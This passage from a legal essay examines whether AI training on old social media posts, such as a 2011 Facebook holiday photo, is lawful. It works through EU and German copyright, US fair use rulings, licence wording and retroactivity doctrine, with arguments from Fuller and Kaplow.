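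*COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* (2020) surveyed people about a technology that was changing during the study. Its questions described how things worked instead of using terms that might go out of fashion, and once a question had appeared, the researchers corrected only typing errors. They left privacy out until the last two questions so that participants would not try to sound more careful than they were. A yearly survey on posts could follow the same rules and include uses that no company has yet announced. If a platform adopted one of those uses in 2035, a judge would have a record of what people had predicted, and what they had claimed, when they wrote their posts in 2026.

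### What a court can do with a survey

If the legal test is normative, a survey cannot decide the case, because most people might object to a lawful practice or accept an unlawful one. If majority opposition could defeat a legitimate interest, that legal ground would also become a form of majority consent. In *Chatrie*, Justice Kagan refused to let a person's protection depend on how many others had switched on a feature. By the same reasoning, a user's protection should not depend on how many other users mind AI training.

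Surveys are more useful for testing the facts that judges rely on. The Cologne judges, for example, found Meta's emails clear after only a summary review of the evidence. In a full trial, an expert could show the email to a sample of users and ask what it would let Meta do with a photo from 2011. German judges can appoint the expert, which would remove doubts about who sponsored the survey. If most users could not tell from the email that old posts were included, the opt-out would count for less as a safeguard, whatever users were entitled to expect.

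A survey of people's claims, rather than their wishes, could also help a judge tell whether others would recognise a poster's claim as a rule or only as a personal preference. If nine in ten people, including those who would happily let Meta use their own posts, agreed that Meta should ask first, that would be evidence of a shared rule. The Twitter survey came closest to finding this pattern.

Judges should not use surveys in the same way to take protection away. A poll showing that most users had come to accept training on old posts could be evidence of a new norm, or of resignation because companies had gone ahead with it. Even real acceptance would apply to the users' own posts, and would not mean that the friend on the quay had given permission.

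## Copyright and uses unknown at publication

The friend on the quay has no copyright in the 2011 photo unless the friend took it. The right belongs to the photographer, who could be a passer-by, but suppose the account holder used a self-timer. German law protects even an ordinary snapshot for fifty years, so the account holder still has rights in the photo. The ferry caption is probably too short and ordinary to count as a work, and the comment on rail fares may or may not count as one.

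Developers copy a photo when they collect it and prepare it for training. This infringes copyright unless the author agreed to it or an exception applies. Expectations matter a good deal to what an author agreed to, but much less to the exceptions, which AI companies mostly rely on.

### The public the author had in mind

Authors in the EU also control the "communication" of their work to the public, which includes putting it on a website. In *Svensson* (2014), Swedish journalists sued a company that gave its customers links to their articles on a newspaper's open website. The Court of Justice held that such a link infringes copyright only if it reaches a "new public", one that the rightholder did not take into account when first allowing publication. Because the articles had no paywall, the judges concluded that the journalists had all internet users in mind and that the links reached nobody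 new. They did not need to know what the journalists had actually pictured.

In *Renckhoff* (2018), the Court drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. Photographer Dirk Renckhoff had let a travel website publish his picture of Córdoba. A pupil at a German school downloaded it for a Spanish presentation, which the school put on its own website. Anyone could see the picture on either site, but the Court held that Renckhoff had only the travel site's visitors in mind when he allowed publication.

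Control explains the difference between linking to a picture and posting a copy better than anything the authors imagined. Renckhoff could break every link to his picture by taking it off the travel site, but that would not remove the school's copy. The judges gave this reason, and added that it didn't matter whether he had restricted what visitors could do with the picture. An author has even less control over a trained model than over a school's website, so their reasoning supports people who object to AI training. The new-public rule helps them less, because a developer who copies a photo and trains on it in private has not communicated it to anyone. The rule becomes relevant when a finished product shows people something recognisable.

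The pending case *Like Company v Google* will test that. A Hungarian news publisher is suing over articles that Google's chatbot Gemini retrieved and summarised. Google argues that its answers reach no new public, as William Fry's *CJEU to Rule on AI Chatbots and Copyright* explains. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), proposed that reusing press articles in this way can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges often follow such advice but don't have to. In late November Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation.

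### When silence counts as permission

Judges sometimes infer permission from what an author did or failed to do. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, put 51 of his writings on a website and then sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages in its search results. He knew that a short "no-archive" tag would have prevented this and chose not to use it. In *Field v. Google* (2006), the judge found that Field had set out to manufacture the claim. The judge also found that he had impliedly licensed the use, because he knew about it and his silence encouraged it.

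Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in its thumbnails judgment of 2010. An artist had put pictures of her work online, and Google's image search showed small versions of them. There was no sign that she wanted this. The judges held that she had agreed anyway, because she had published the pictures openly without using the available means to block image search. They reasoned that anyone who does this must expect the uses customary in the circumstances.

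That formula is an expectation test, and it is open to the circularity objection. If "customary" means common, companies can give themselves permission by all doing the same thing. The Munich Regional Court avoided this result in November 2025, when it ruled on a suit by the music rights society GEMA over song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The court held that rightholders had not consented, because training was not a customary use that they had to expect. By then, three years after ChatGPT's release, any songwriter could predict that developers would train on lyrics found online. The finding would therefore be wrong as a forecast, and it makes sense only as a claim about what songwriters had to put up with.

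The facts of the thumbnails case also differ from those of AI training. Image search sends visitors to the artist's page, and she could have blocked it while keeping the page online. A chatbot trained on her pictures does not send her visitors, and in 2011 nobody could have blocked AI crawlers while still allowing search engines.

The Court of Justice set a stricter standard for treating silence as consent in *Soulier and Doke* (2016). France had passed a law to bring back out-of-print twentieth-century books. A national library database listed the titles, and authors had six months to object before a collecting society could license digital editions. The writers Marc Soulier and Sara Doke challenged the decree implementing the law. The Court accepted that an author's consent can be implicit, but only if every author has actually been informed of the planned use and of how to prevent it.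 The French system did not ensure this. Some authors might never have heard of the database, so their failure to object did not show consent.

This rule fits the argument from silence almost exactly. A scraper that informs nobody would fail it. Meta would have a stronger case because it wrote to its account holders, though the judges did not say whether "actually informed" means that they received a message or that they read it. Most users in noyb's survey did not remember reading Meta's messages, so an account holder could rely on *Soulier and Doke* in a dispute about consent. Meta would answer that it needs no consent because an exception covers training.

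EU lawmakers reached a similar answer for the French books. The Court had told France what counts as consent, but in 2019 the lawmakers removed the need for it. They allowed collecting societies to license out-of-print works again, with an opt-out and public announcements in place of individual notice.

### The argument that surprise should cost the author

So far an unforeseen use has been a reason to protect the person who made the work. The law professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh (2009), in *Foreseeability and Copyright Incentives*, argues the reverse. He proposes that copyright should cover a copier's use only if the use was reasonably foreseeable when the author created the work. The idea comes from the common law, which often limits people's liability to consequences they could have foreseen. His argument has three steps:

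1. Copyright is there to give people a reason to create.
2. A use that nobody could foresee gave the author no reason to create.
3. Letting the author control that use restricts everyone else and encourages nothing, so the author should not have that control.

The step about incentives has good support in the United States, where the Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Justin Hughes (2009) calls incentives the dominant justification in *Copyright and Its Rewards, Foreseen and Unforeseen*, a reply in the same journal. Continental European law also treats a work as an expression of its author's personality, which gives the author a claim unrelated to incentives. Old posts pose a more awkward problem for this step. The person in Germany would have taken the holiday photo without any copyright. If incentives are the only reason for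 the right, the person has no good complaint against a company that prints the photo on postcards, even though that use was foreseeable in 2011. The first step therefore defeats casual posters' claims whether or not the use was foreseeable.

The second step is doubtful for professionals. Publishers and film studios have long bought rights in all media "now known or hereafter devised", which they would not do if unknown uses were worthless to them, and some of what they pay reaches authors. An author can expect new uses without knowing what they will be. Balganesh answers that creators' cognitive limits make incentives less effective, and he is surely right that few novelists in 2011 wrote more because of inventions they could not name. His answer is weaker for a news agency that pays for an archive partly because new buyers for archives keep appearing.

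Foreseeability also depends on how a court describes the use. By 2011 Google had been scanning library books for years, and authors had sued over it. A novelist who followed the news could have foreseen computers analysing novels in bulk, but not computers writing them. A court applying Balganesh's test would have to choose between those descriptions, and its choice would decide the case.

The third step leaves out what happens after creation. Perhaps the prospect of controlling AI training did not motivate an illustrator to make her drawings in 2011. But she is still working, and now competes with image generators trained on those drawings. If that drives her out of the profession, the public loses the drawings she would have made next. Balganesh can reply that copyright would still cover AI training on her new drawings, because such training is now foreseeable. That helps her only if developers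 can't build good enough generators from old drawings.

Balganesh's test sorts posts by date, much as the Cologne judges did, but gives the opposite result. The table assumes that each post qualifies for copyright.

| | Holiday photo, 2011 | Comment on rail fares, January 2023 | Post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne court, privacy law | Unexpected, so Meta needs a stronger justification | Unexpected, so Meta needs a stronger justification | Expected |
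| Balganesh's test, copyright | Unforeseeable, so anyone may train on it | Arguable | Foreseeable, so the author keeps control |

A company could therefore want to argue to a privacy regulator that people could foresee AI training on their photos, and to a copyright judge that nobody could have foreseen it for the same photo. These arguments don't strictly contradict each other if the two laws have different purposes, but a judge who heard both from one company could reasonably be suspicious. American courts have not adopted Balganesh's test.

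### Contracts older than the medium

Judges have often had to decide whether a contract covers a medium that barely existed when the parties signed it. In 1939 Disney paid Igor Stravinsky $6,000 for a license to use *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia*. The contract let Disney record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in a motion picture. Disney released *Fantasia* on video in 1991 and took in more than $360 million, and Stravinsky's publisher sued.

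In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Walt Disney* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York read the licence as covering video. The judges refused to favour either authors or licensees. They reasoned that if the ordinary meaning of the words covers a new use, whoever wants an exception should have negotiated one. They also noted evidence of a small market for watching films at home in 1939, so the use was not completely unforeseeable. They acknowledged that it was unfortunate for an author to miss the profits from an unforeseen medium.

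The same approach helped authors a few years later. Contracts from the 1960s to the 1980s gave Random House the right to publish novels by Kurt Vonnegut, William Styron and Robert Parker "in book form". When a start-up called Rosetta Books sold electronic editions under new agreements with the writers, Random House sued to stop it. In *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001), a federal judge in New York refused to block the sales because "book form" did not naturally include digital files. An appeals court upheld the decision the next year.

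In 2011 Facebook's terms gave the company a worldwide, royalty-free licence "to use any IP content" that users posted. Under the *Boosey* approach, that wording is broad enough to cover training. But Facebook users, unlike Stravinsky, could not negotiate their terms, and judges commonly read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. The licence also ended when the user deleted the content, unless other people had shared it and kept it. Deleting a photo cannot end its use in a model already trained on it, which is some evidence that the parties were not licensing training. In 2012 a Berlin court struck down the clause for German users after a complaint by the country's federation of consumer organisations.

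From 1966 to the end of 2007, section 31(4) of the German Copyright Act made a licence void as far as it covered types of use that were still unknown when the parties signed. Authors therefore kept the rights to uses they could not have foreseen. A publisher with a contract from 1970 who wanted to put a book on the internet had to find the author or the heirs and ask permission. But a good deal of older writing and film stayed in the archives because nobody could track down all the rights holders.

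Since 2008, section 31a of the German Copyright Act has allowed licences for types of use unknown when the licence is granted, if they are in writing. The author can revoke the licence until three months after the company sends notice of the new use to the author's last known address, and is entitled to separate payment once the use begins. Clicking a sign-up button doesn't normally meet the writing requirement. It is debatable whether AI training is a separate type of use, but if it is, Facebook's terms could hardly have licensed it in 2011, whatever their wording.

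Lawmakers also had to deal with existing contracts. Under section 137l, authors who had given a publisher essentially all their exclusive rights between 1966 and 2007 were treated as having also granted rights to uses unknown at the time, unless they objected. They had one year to object to uses that had become known by 2008, such as online publishing. For uses that become known later, they have three months from the day the publisher sends notice. Authors who do not object have a right to extra payment, which collecting societies claim for them.

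Section 137l is the closest legal precedent for what Meta did in 2025. Meta's terms were less generous, since it gave users about six weeks to object and paid them nothing. Section 137l was worse in one respect, because nobody had to write to authors about uses that were already known when it took effect. A poet who did not follow copyright reform lost the right to object without learning that it existed, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's later judgment in *Soulier and Doke*. The section does not apply to Facebook posts, because users keep their rights and grant only a non-exclusive licence.

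### Fair use

Under the fair use doctrine, American judges can allow an unlicensed use without finding any agreement to it. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. None refers to what the author expected. Christina Bohannan argues in *Copyright Harm, Foreseeability, and Fair Use* (2007) that the Supreme Court's cases fit an approach based on harm to the copyright holder. The AI rulings so far mostly support her view.

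Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books was fair use in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. The authors who sued feared a flood of competing works, and he compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would lead to competing works. He also held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled the piracy claims, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

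In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but only because the thirteen authors had offered hardly any evidence of market harm. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A model can produce endless competing books, and he worried that these could keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to carry on writing. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren left this out. Balganesh's third step also leaves out the effect of copying old books on people who have yet to write new ones.

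The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, built a search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a judgment. A contractor working for Ross used thousands of these to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from judgments, rated from "great" to "irrelevant". Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross, an aspiring direct competitor, had used them for a highly similar purpose.

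Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public judgments. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the judges found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free judgments but used the headnotes because that was easier, which the court did not accept as a justification for copying.

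Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Ross's system only retrieved text, and the court stressed that it was not generative AI. Kevin Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' group, thinks chatbot makers should still be concerned (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases.

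Neither reading changes much for the ferry photo. A holiday photo and a chatbot have different purposes, and Meta was not trying to take over the market for pictures of the quay. The point about ease is more promising. If Meta had enough recent posts to train a good model, it copied the old ones because they were already on its servers. Even so, someone who never meant to sell anything has no market to lose, so fair use offers the least to people who posted for their friends.

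### Expected licence fees

Expectations can still matter to fair use through the market factor. An author who loses sales because of a copy has been harmed. It is less clear whether missing out on a fee for the copying itself also counts as harm. If every unpaid fee counted, no use could be fair, because the copier could always have paid, but if none counted, authors could never develop a new market.

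In a 1994 case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles, the appeals court in New York proposed that judges consider only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Judges have to forecast whether a market is likely to be developed, but they do so as of the dispute, so it doesn't matter whether the author had licensing income in mind when writing.

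In the San Francisco cases, Alsup held that the law does not entitle authors to a market in licences for AI training. Chhabria agreed that lost licence fees did not count, because counting them would be circular. The authors could charge for training only if training without a licence were unlawful, which was the question he had to decide.

In the Ross case, by contrast, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had harmed a potential market for AI training data, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* recounts. Frankfurt Kurnit notes doubt about whether Thomson Reuters had ever meant to license headnotes for this. In its appeal brief, Thomson Reuters (2025) claimed harm to the market for its training material as well as to Westlaw. The company had a better claim than most to have foreseen such a use, because it had trained its own search tool on the headnotes, but it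 had refused Ross a licence. According to Sterne Kessler, the two sides argued at the June 2026 appeal hearing over whether a training-data market existed at all. Brinsa writes that the ruling on market harm rests on the simpler ground that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

If judges come to count lost training fees, the spread of AI will help authors. Each licence a developer buys is evidence that a market exists, which counts against developers who did not buy one. This is the circularity objection in reverse, and it gives companies a reason not to start paying for licences.

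People who wrote old posts would see little of the money from licensing them. Reddit agreed in 2024 to let Google use its users' posts for AI, so a market now exists, but Reddit collects the payments. Nobody would pay a fee for a single photo of a ferry, so its owner could not show a judge any lost income.

### The text and data mining exception

EU law has no general fair use doctrine, but Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved the right to mine them. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. For works published online, the reservation must be machine-readable.

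An author who says nothing has no claim under this rule, however long ago the work appeared. The rule treats the user who died in 2019 the same as one who read every email from Meta. Nobody has to inform either of them, although *Soulier and Doke* would require it if the use depended on consent. An author's expectations matter only if the author states them in advance, in a form that software can read.

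Some rightholders object that lawmakers in 2019 did not have chatbots in mind, so the exception now covers a use unknown when they adopted it. This objection is stronger as a criticism of policy than as a reading of the law. Germany's lawmakers mentioned machine learning when they wrote the exception into national law as section 44b. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers to respect reservations under Article 4, which would be odd if the article had nothing to do with training.

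The leading case on reservations concerns a photographer, Robert Kneschke, and LAION, a German non-profit that compiles datasets for AI. Kneschke had licensed a photo to a picture agency, which put it on its website with a watermark. In the second half of 2021, soon after section 44b took effect, LAION downloaded the photo and used software to check whether its description matched the picture. LAION was building a list of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. The agency's terms, written in plain English, prohibited visitors from using "automated programs" to access, download or scrape anything on the site.

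On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the judges applied the general mining exception and, separately, the exception for scientific research. The lower court had relied only on the research exception and had leaned towards accepting the agency's opt-out.

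The appeal judges agreed that the words forbade what LAION did, and that Kneschke could rely on them although the agency had written them. The opt-out failed because it was not machine-readable. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that software had to be able to interpret the sentence as a ban, not just extract it from the page. The judges assessed this by the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Kneschke had not shown that suitable tools existed then, and generative AI systems that could understand such text did not appear until late 2022. His argument that someone could easily have programmed a detector in 2021 came too late for the judges to consider.

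The moment of use therefore decides whether a reservation counts, as it would decide expectations under the use rule. The wording on the agency's site meant the same thing to a human reader throughout. It was ineffective in 2021, but the judges left open the possibility that it would work against a company that copies the photo today with software that can read it. In the ruling's defence, nobody could read the terms of every site behind billions of images, and lawmakers asked for machine-readable reservations for that reason. But the judges were harder on Kneschke than they needed to be when they also weighed the possibility of opting out in LAION's favour, because his agency had tried to opt out.

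Under the use rule in privacy law, a company benefits from waiting. Copyright instead favors companies that copied early, because those that wait have more opt-outs to obey. Chatbots can read opt-outs written in plain sentences, which crawlers in 2021 could not.

Bird & Bird reads the judgment as extending the exception to generative AI training, but CMS reports more cautiously that the judges thought it irrelevant to the case whether later training would qualify, since LAION had only matched pictures with descriptions. The outcome is also unsettled because the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could refer the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

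Guidance from the EU's Court of Justice may take longer still. The Hungarian court in *Like Company* asked whether the exception covers training, but Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He discussed the question anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), calling some of his views provisional. One of these is that training reproduces the works, so a developer needs either permission or an exception. He also considered whether EU law applies to training outside the EU, which matters to anyone whose photo ends up on a server elsewhere.

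The account holder in Germany can do little with any of this, because Facebook users cannot edit the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. They may be able to rely on Facebook's own restrictions against an outside scraper, since the Hamburg judges let Kneschke rely on the restrictions of a company he had licensed. Against Meta, they would need a reservation of their own. A current model can certainly read a line added today to the 2011 caption saying that nobody may use the photo to train AI, but whether a court would accept that line as a reservation is an open question. It would also do nothing about the copies Meta made in 2025.

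Reserving a right also helps only those with the means to use it. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Thibault Schrepel (2026) asks whether the weaker side has an effective way of saying no, and points out that no competition authority has found that press publishers can bargain with Google. If newspapers can't bargain with Google, someone who posted a holiday album has even less chance.

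## Whether training on old posts is retroactive

Someone who posted a holiday album cannot bargain with a large company, but they can complain that it changed the rules after the album was online. Lawyers call a rule retroactive when it gives new legal consequences to something people have already done. Courts distrust such rules, and both sides of the dispute over old posts appeal to that distrust. Users object that a practice from 2025 applies to posts from 2011, while developers object that a ban or fine would apply to models they have already built.

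### Two legal tests

American judges apply a test for retroactivity from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf resigned from her job in 1986 after a colleague repeatedly harassed her. The law at the time gave her no right to damages. Congress created one in November 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the Court held that it did not cover the earlier harassment.

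They explained that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets plans people made under the old one. A ban on gambling harms someone who has half built a casino, but it governs only future gambling. Judges should ask whether the law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". A law does this if it takes away rights people had when they acted, increases their liability for what they did, or adds duties to finished transactions. Damages are a remedy for past conduct, whereas an order to stop doing something governs future conduct. Congress can make a civil law retroactive, within constitutional limits, but it must say so clearly.

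Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguishes two kinds of retroactivity, as it explained in *Corporation tax provision with retroactive effect on surplus profit transfers* (2023). A law has real retroactive effect if it imposes burdens based on events that ended before its publication, and the constitution normally forbids this. A law has quasi-retroactive effect if its burdens begin after publication but result from something already under way. Lawmakers may pass such a law if the public interest outweighs people's legitimate reliance on the old one.

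Reliance on the old law counts for less where courts have not settled what it means, and for even less once a bill to change it is before parliament. In the tax case, the judges gave the most protection to companies that had signed certain five-year agreements between 5 March 2003, when the highest tax court's favourable ruling appeared, and 13 August 2004, when the government introduced a bill to reverse it. As under the posting rule, they assessed what each company could expect on the day it committed itself.

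### New uses of old material

Neither test strictly applies to Meta's training, because Meta changed its own practice rather than the law. The comparison is still useful, since Meta sets terms that its users cannot negotiate.

For most account holders, the training resembles quasi-retroactivity. The ferry photo went up in 2011, but Facebook was still displaying it in April 2025 and its owner could still hide or delete it. But a user who died in 2019 could do nothing more about their profile, and someone whose photo a scraper had copied in 2012 and kept could do nothing more about the copy. For them the matter was already closed, so training on their posts is closer to the kind of retroactivity that German judges normally forbid.

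New law for old conduct raises a separate problem. The table applies both tests to three measures that lawmakers might adopt in 2027.

| Measure | *Landgraf* test | German test |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on training new models on posts from before 2022 | Not retroactive, since it governs future training | Quasi-retroactive at most, for companies that have already collected the posts |
| A ban on selling models already trained on such posts | Probably not retroactive, though it makes finished work worthless | Quasi-retroactive, and hard to justify without a transition period |
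| Damages for training that was lawful when it took place | Retroactive | Real retroactivity, normally unconstitutional |

The table omits judges who enforce an existing law against earlier training, because that law was already in force when the training happened. A ruling in 2027 that Meta broke the GDPR in 2025 might surprise the company, but the GDPR had applied since 2018.

### The users' argument

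Users can object to the training in terms that resemble the law on retroactivity:

1. The exchange was complete when the person posted. They gave Facebook a photo, and Facebook gave them a place to show it.
2. The terms of that exchange did not include AI training.
3. Nobody may add terms to a completed exchange without the other side's agreement.

The claim that the exchange was complete is the weak point. Facebook kept hosting the photo for fourteen years, and the person kept using the service. In a continuing arrangement, one side may propose new terms for the future, just as a gym may raise its fees next year but may not bill members again for last year. Meta proposed new terms in its April 2025 notice, though it counted silence as acceptance. The exchange became final on 27 May, when training began and the person could no longer take the photo back.

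Whether the terms left out AI training depends on the post. If the terms are what both sides understood, they plainly left it out for the 2011 photo, although Facebook's written licence was broad enough for a company to argue otherwise. The answer is much less clear for the August 2024 post.

The rule against adding terms to a finished exchange is sound, and it protects people who had no chance to withdraw, such as dead users, people who abandoned their accounts and never saw the notice, and the friend on the quay, who was never a party to the exchange. An active user who read the email has a different complaint, about how clear the notice was and how long they had to respond.

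### The developers' argument

Developers have a mirror image of this argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, put it to the US Copyright Office in October 2023. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Comments of a16z* (2023), the firm wrote that investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that copyright law allowed copying to extract statistical facts. A change would disrupt "settled expectations". The argument has three premises:

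1. Developers collected and used the material lawfully.
2. They invested in reliance on the law as it stood.
3. A new rule should not destroy the value of investments that people made under the old one.

The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) rejected the first premise, saying that developers' expectations "have no basis in the law" because fair use depends on the particulars of each case and generative AI was an entirely new use. The publishers added that rightholders had always expected companies to ask permission. Both sides were partly describing their own hopes, but the publishers were right that the law was unsettled. Andreessen Horowitz relied on rulings about search engines, book search and video game emulators, and no American judge had yet ruled on training generative AI. Those rulings gave investors a reasonable basis for a forecast but no guarantee. Under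 the German approach, reliance on disputed law counts for little.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and Meta on AI training. A company that started a model after those rulings has a better claim to have relied on the law than one that started in 2021, although the Ross decision of September 2026 weakened that claim. In Europe the claim is weak whenever the company started, because privacy regulators had never approved such training.

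Few people doubt that developers invested heavily, but it is harder to say what they are owed for it. Lawmakers can change the rules for the future even when this upsets existing investments, as the casino example shows, but they may have to limit the harm. A German law on offshore wind farms ended ongoing planning procedures and cancelled existing permits. The Federal Constitutional Court found its effect quasi-retroactive and not entirely justified. That supports giving developers with models in progress time to adjust, but not a permanent right to train in the same way.

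The two arguments depend on the same principle, that people should not lose out because the rules changed after they acted. A developer who asks lawmakers to spare its existing models therefore needs to explain why the principle does not protect the person who posted the ferry photo. It could answer that investors relied on court rulings, whereas posters relied on a vague understanding of what people do with holiday pictures. That difference is real, but investors also had lawyers who could warn them that the law might change, and nobody in 2011 could have warned the poster about generative AI. Andreessen Horowitz counted blog posts, social media threads and customer reviews among the material that developers need, but gave no weight to what the people who wrote them expected.

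### How lawmakers have handled old data, models and works

The GDPR did not exempt old data. Recital 171 gave companies two years, from May 2016 to May 2018, to bring processing already under way into line with the regulation. Companies also had to ask people for consent again if the way they had first obtained it fell short of the new standard. The ferry photo, seven years old by then, came under the new rules along with everything else on Facebook's servers.

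EU lawmakers were more lenient with existing models in the AI Act. Under Article 111, companies that put general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for such models, which include a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them begin are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. Companies whose systems were already generating images or text before August 2026 had only until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial.

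According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the European Commission's guidelines do not require companies to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible or would be disproportionately difficult. Companies must disclose and justify such cases. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by another law firm, gives the same account. The exemption is sensible for record-keeping duties, since a company cannot summarise data it failed to record. But it does not excuse a company that broke the GDPR or copyright law when it trained the model, because the AI Act leaves both in place.

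The EU's exception for text and data mining covers any work still in copyright on 7 June 2021, including photos that people had posted years earlier, but it does not excuse copying that a company had finished before that date. A German company that copied the ferry photo for commercial training in 2020 therefore cannot rely on the exception, while one that copied it in 2022 can, unless the owner had reserved the right. Some countries adopted the exception late. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a paper on opt-outs from AI training, dates the relevant Slovak provision to 25 March 2022 and the Czech one to 5 January 2023, so whether the same copying was lawful can depend on the country as well as the year.

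The users' argument is stronger against the exception than against Meta's practice. When the person uploaded the photo in 2011, German copyright law let them refuse such copying by doing nothing. Since 2021 they have had to object in a form that software can read. Lawmakers applied this change to works already online, though they could have limited the exception to works published after it took effect. Under *Landgraf*, the exception would still not be retroactive, because it governs later copying. In the German terms, it comes closer to a quasi-retroactive burden.

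In 1994 Congress changed the rules in the opposite direction by restoring copyright in many foreign works that had been free to use in the United States, including Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*. The conductor Lawrence Golan sued, along with other musicians and publishers who had used such works for free. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–2. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that being free to use a public domain work does not give anyone a right to keep using it.

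Congress had also protected people who had relied on the old position. Nobody owed anything for past performances. Existing users could carry on until the copyright owner gave notice, and then for another twelve months. Someone who had already made a new work from a restored one, such as a film based on a novel, could keep using the new work if they made a reasonable payment.

A similar scheme could work for AI models. Developers would owe nothing for past training that was lawful, would have a year to change their practice, and could keep existing models if they paid. They could hardly call this harsher than what Golan had to accept, because the works he performed had clearly been free to use, whereas the law on training was in dispute. Dissenting in *Golan*, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that the law encouraged nobody to create anything new and left orchestras and libraries searching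 for owners they might never find. Developers would have the same difficulty finding the owners of billions of old posts.

### Fuller on rules that nobody could follow

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller argued that law depends on an internal "morality of order". In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he listed retroactive legislation among eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. Law is supposed to guide what people do, and people cannot follow a rule that has not yet been written. A government that punishes people under a rule written after they acted breaks an understanding with its citizens, who obey in return for being judged by the rules they were given.

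Fuller accepted that retroactive laws can sometimes repair a mistake. He imagined a statute that makes a marriage void unless the certificate has a special stamp, which the state then fails to print. He thought lawmakers should be able to validate the marriages afterwards. He also denied that people who have arranged their affairs under one law should be protected from any later change, since that would freeze the law.

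His reasoning is a strong argument against fining developers under a new statute for training they completed before it existed. It gives less support to users, because including a 2011 post in a training set does not punish the person who posted it. The part of his argument that does apply to users is about having a chance to act. Someone who received a clear notice in April 2025 had that chance, like a taxpayer who reads about a bill before signing a contract, but someone whose photo a scraper copied without telling anyone did not.

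### Kaplow on bearing the risk of change

Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, thinks that people should often bear the cost of legal change. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compared it to the risk of a flood. If the government compensates everyone whose house floods, people build too many houses beside rivers. Similarly, if it exempts existing investments from each new law, people invest too much in things that lawmakers are likely to restrict.

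Suppose a model costs 70 million euros to build and will earn 100 million if the law stays the same, but nothing if lawmakers ban it. If the chance of a ban is 40 per cent, the expected earnings are 60 million, and a careful company does not build the model. If the company knows that lawmakers will exempt existing models, it expects the full 100 million and builds it. The exemption therefore encourages what the ban was meant to prevent. It also rewards companies for building as much as possible before the ban takes effect.

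Kaplow calls arguments from expectations circular, for much the same reason that critics call Harlan's test circular. Investors expect to be spared only if governments normally spare old investments, so their expectations cannot show which policy is right. He adds that large companies with many shareholders can easily bear the risk. Meta is such a company, but the start-ups Andreessen Horowitz was speaking for are not.

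This reasoning would not support a company that claimed its users took the risk of new technology by posting in public, like someone who builds beside a river. People should think about floods before they build, but nobody wanted them to post fewer holiday photos in 2011 in case someone invented chatbots. They also had no idea how large the risk was. In his main analysis, Kaplow assumes that the new government policy is good, which is what makes it wasteful to shield people from it. There is no reason to assume the same about a change that a company makes for its own profit.

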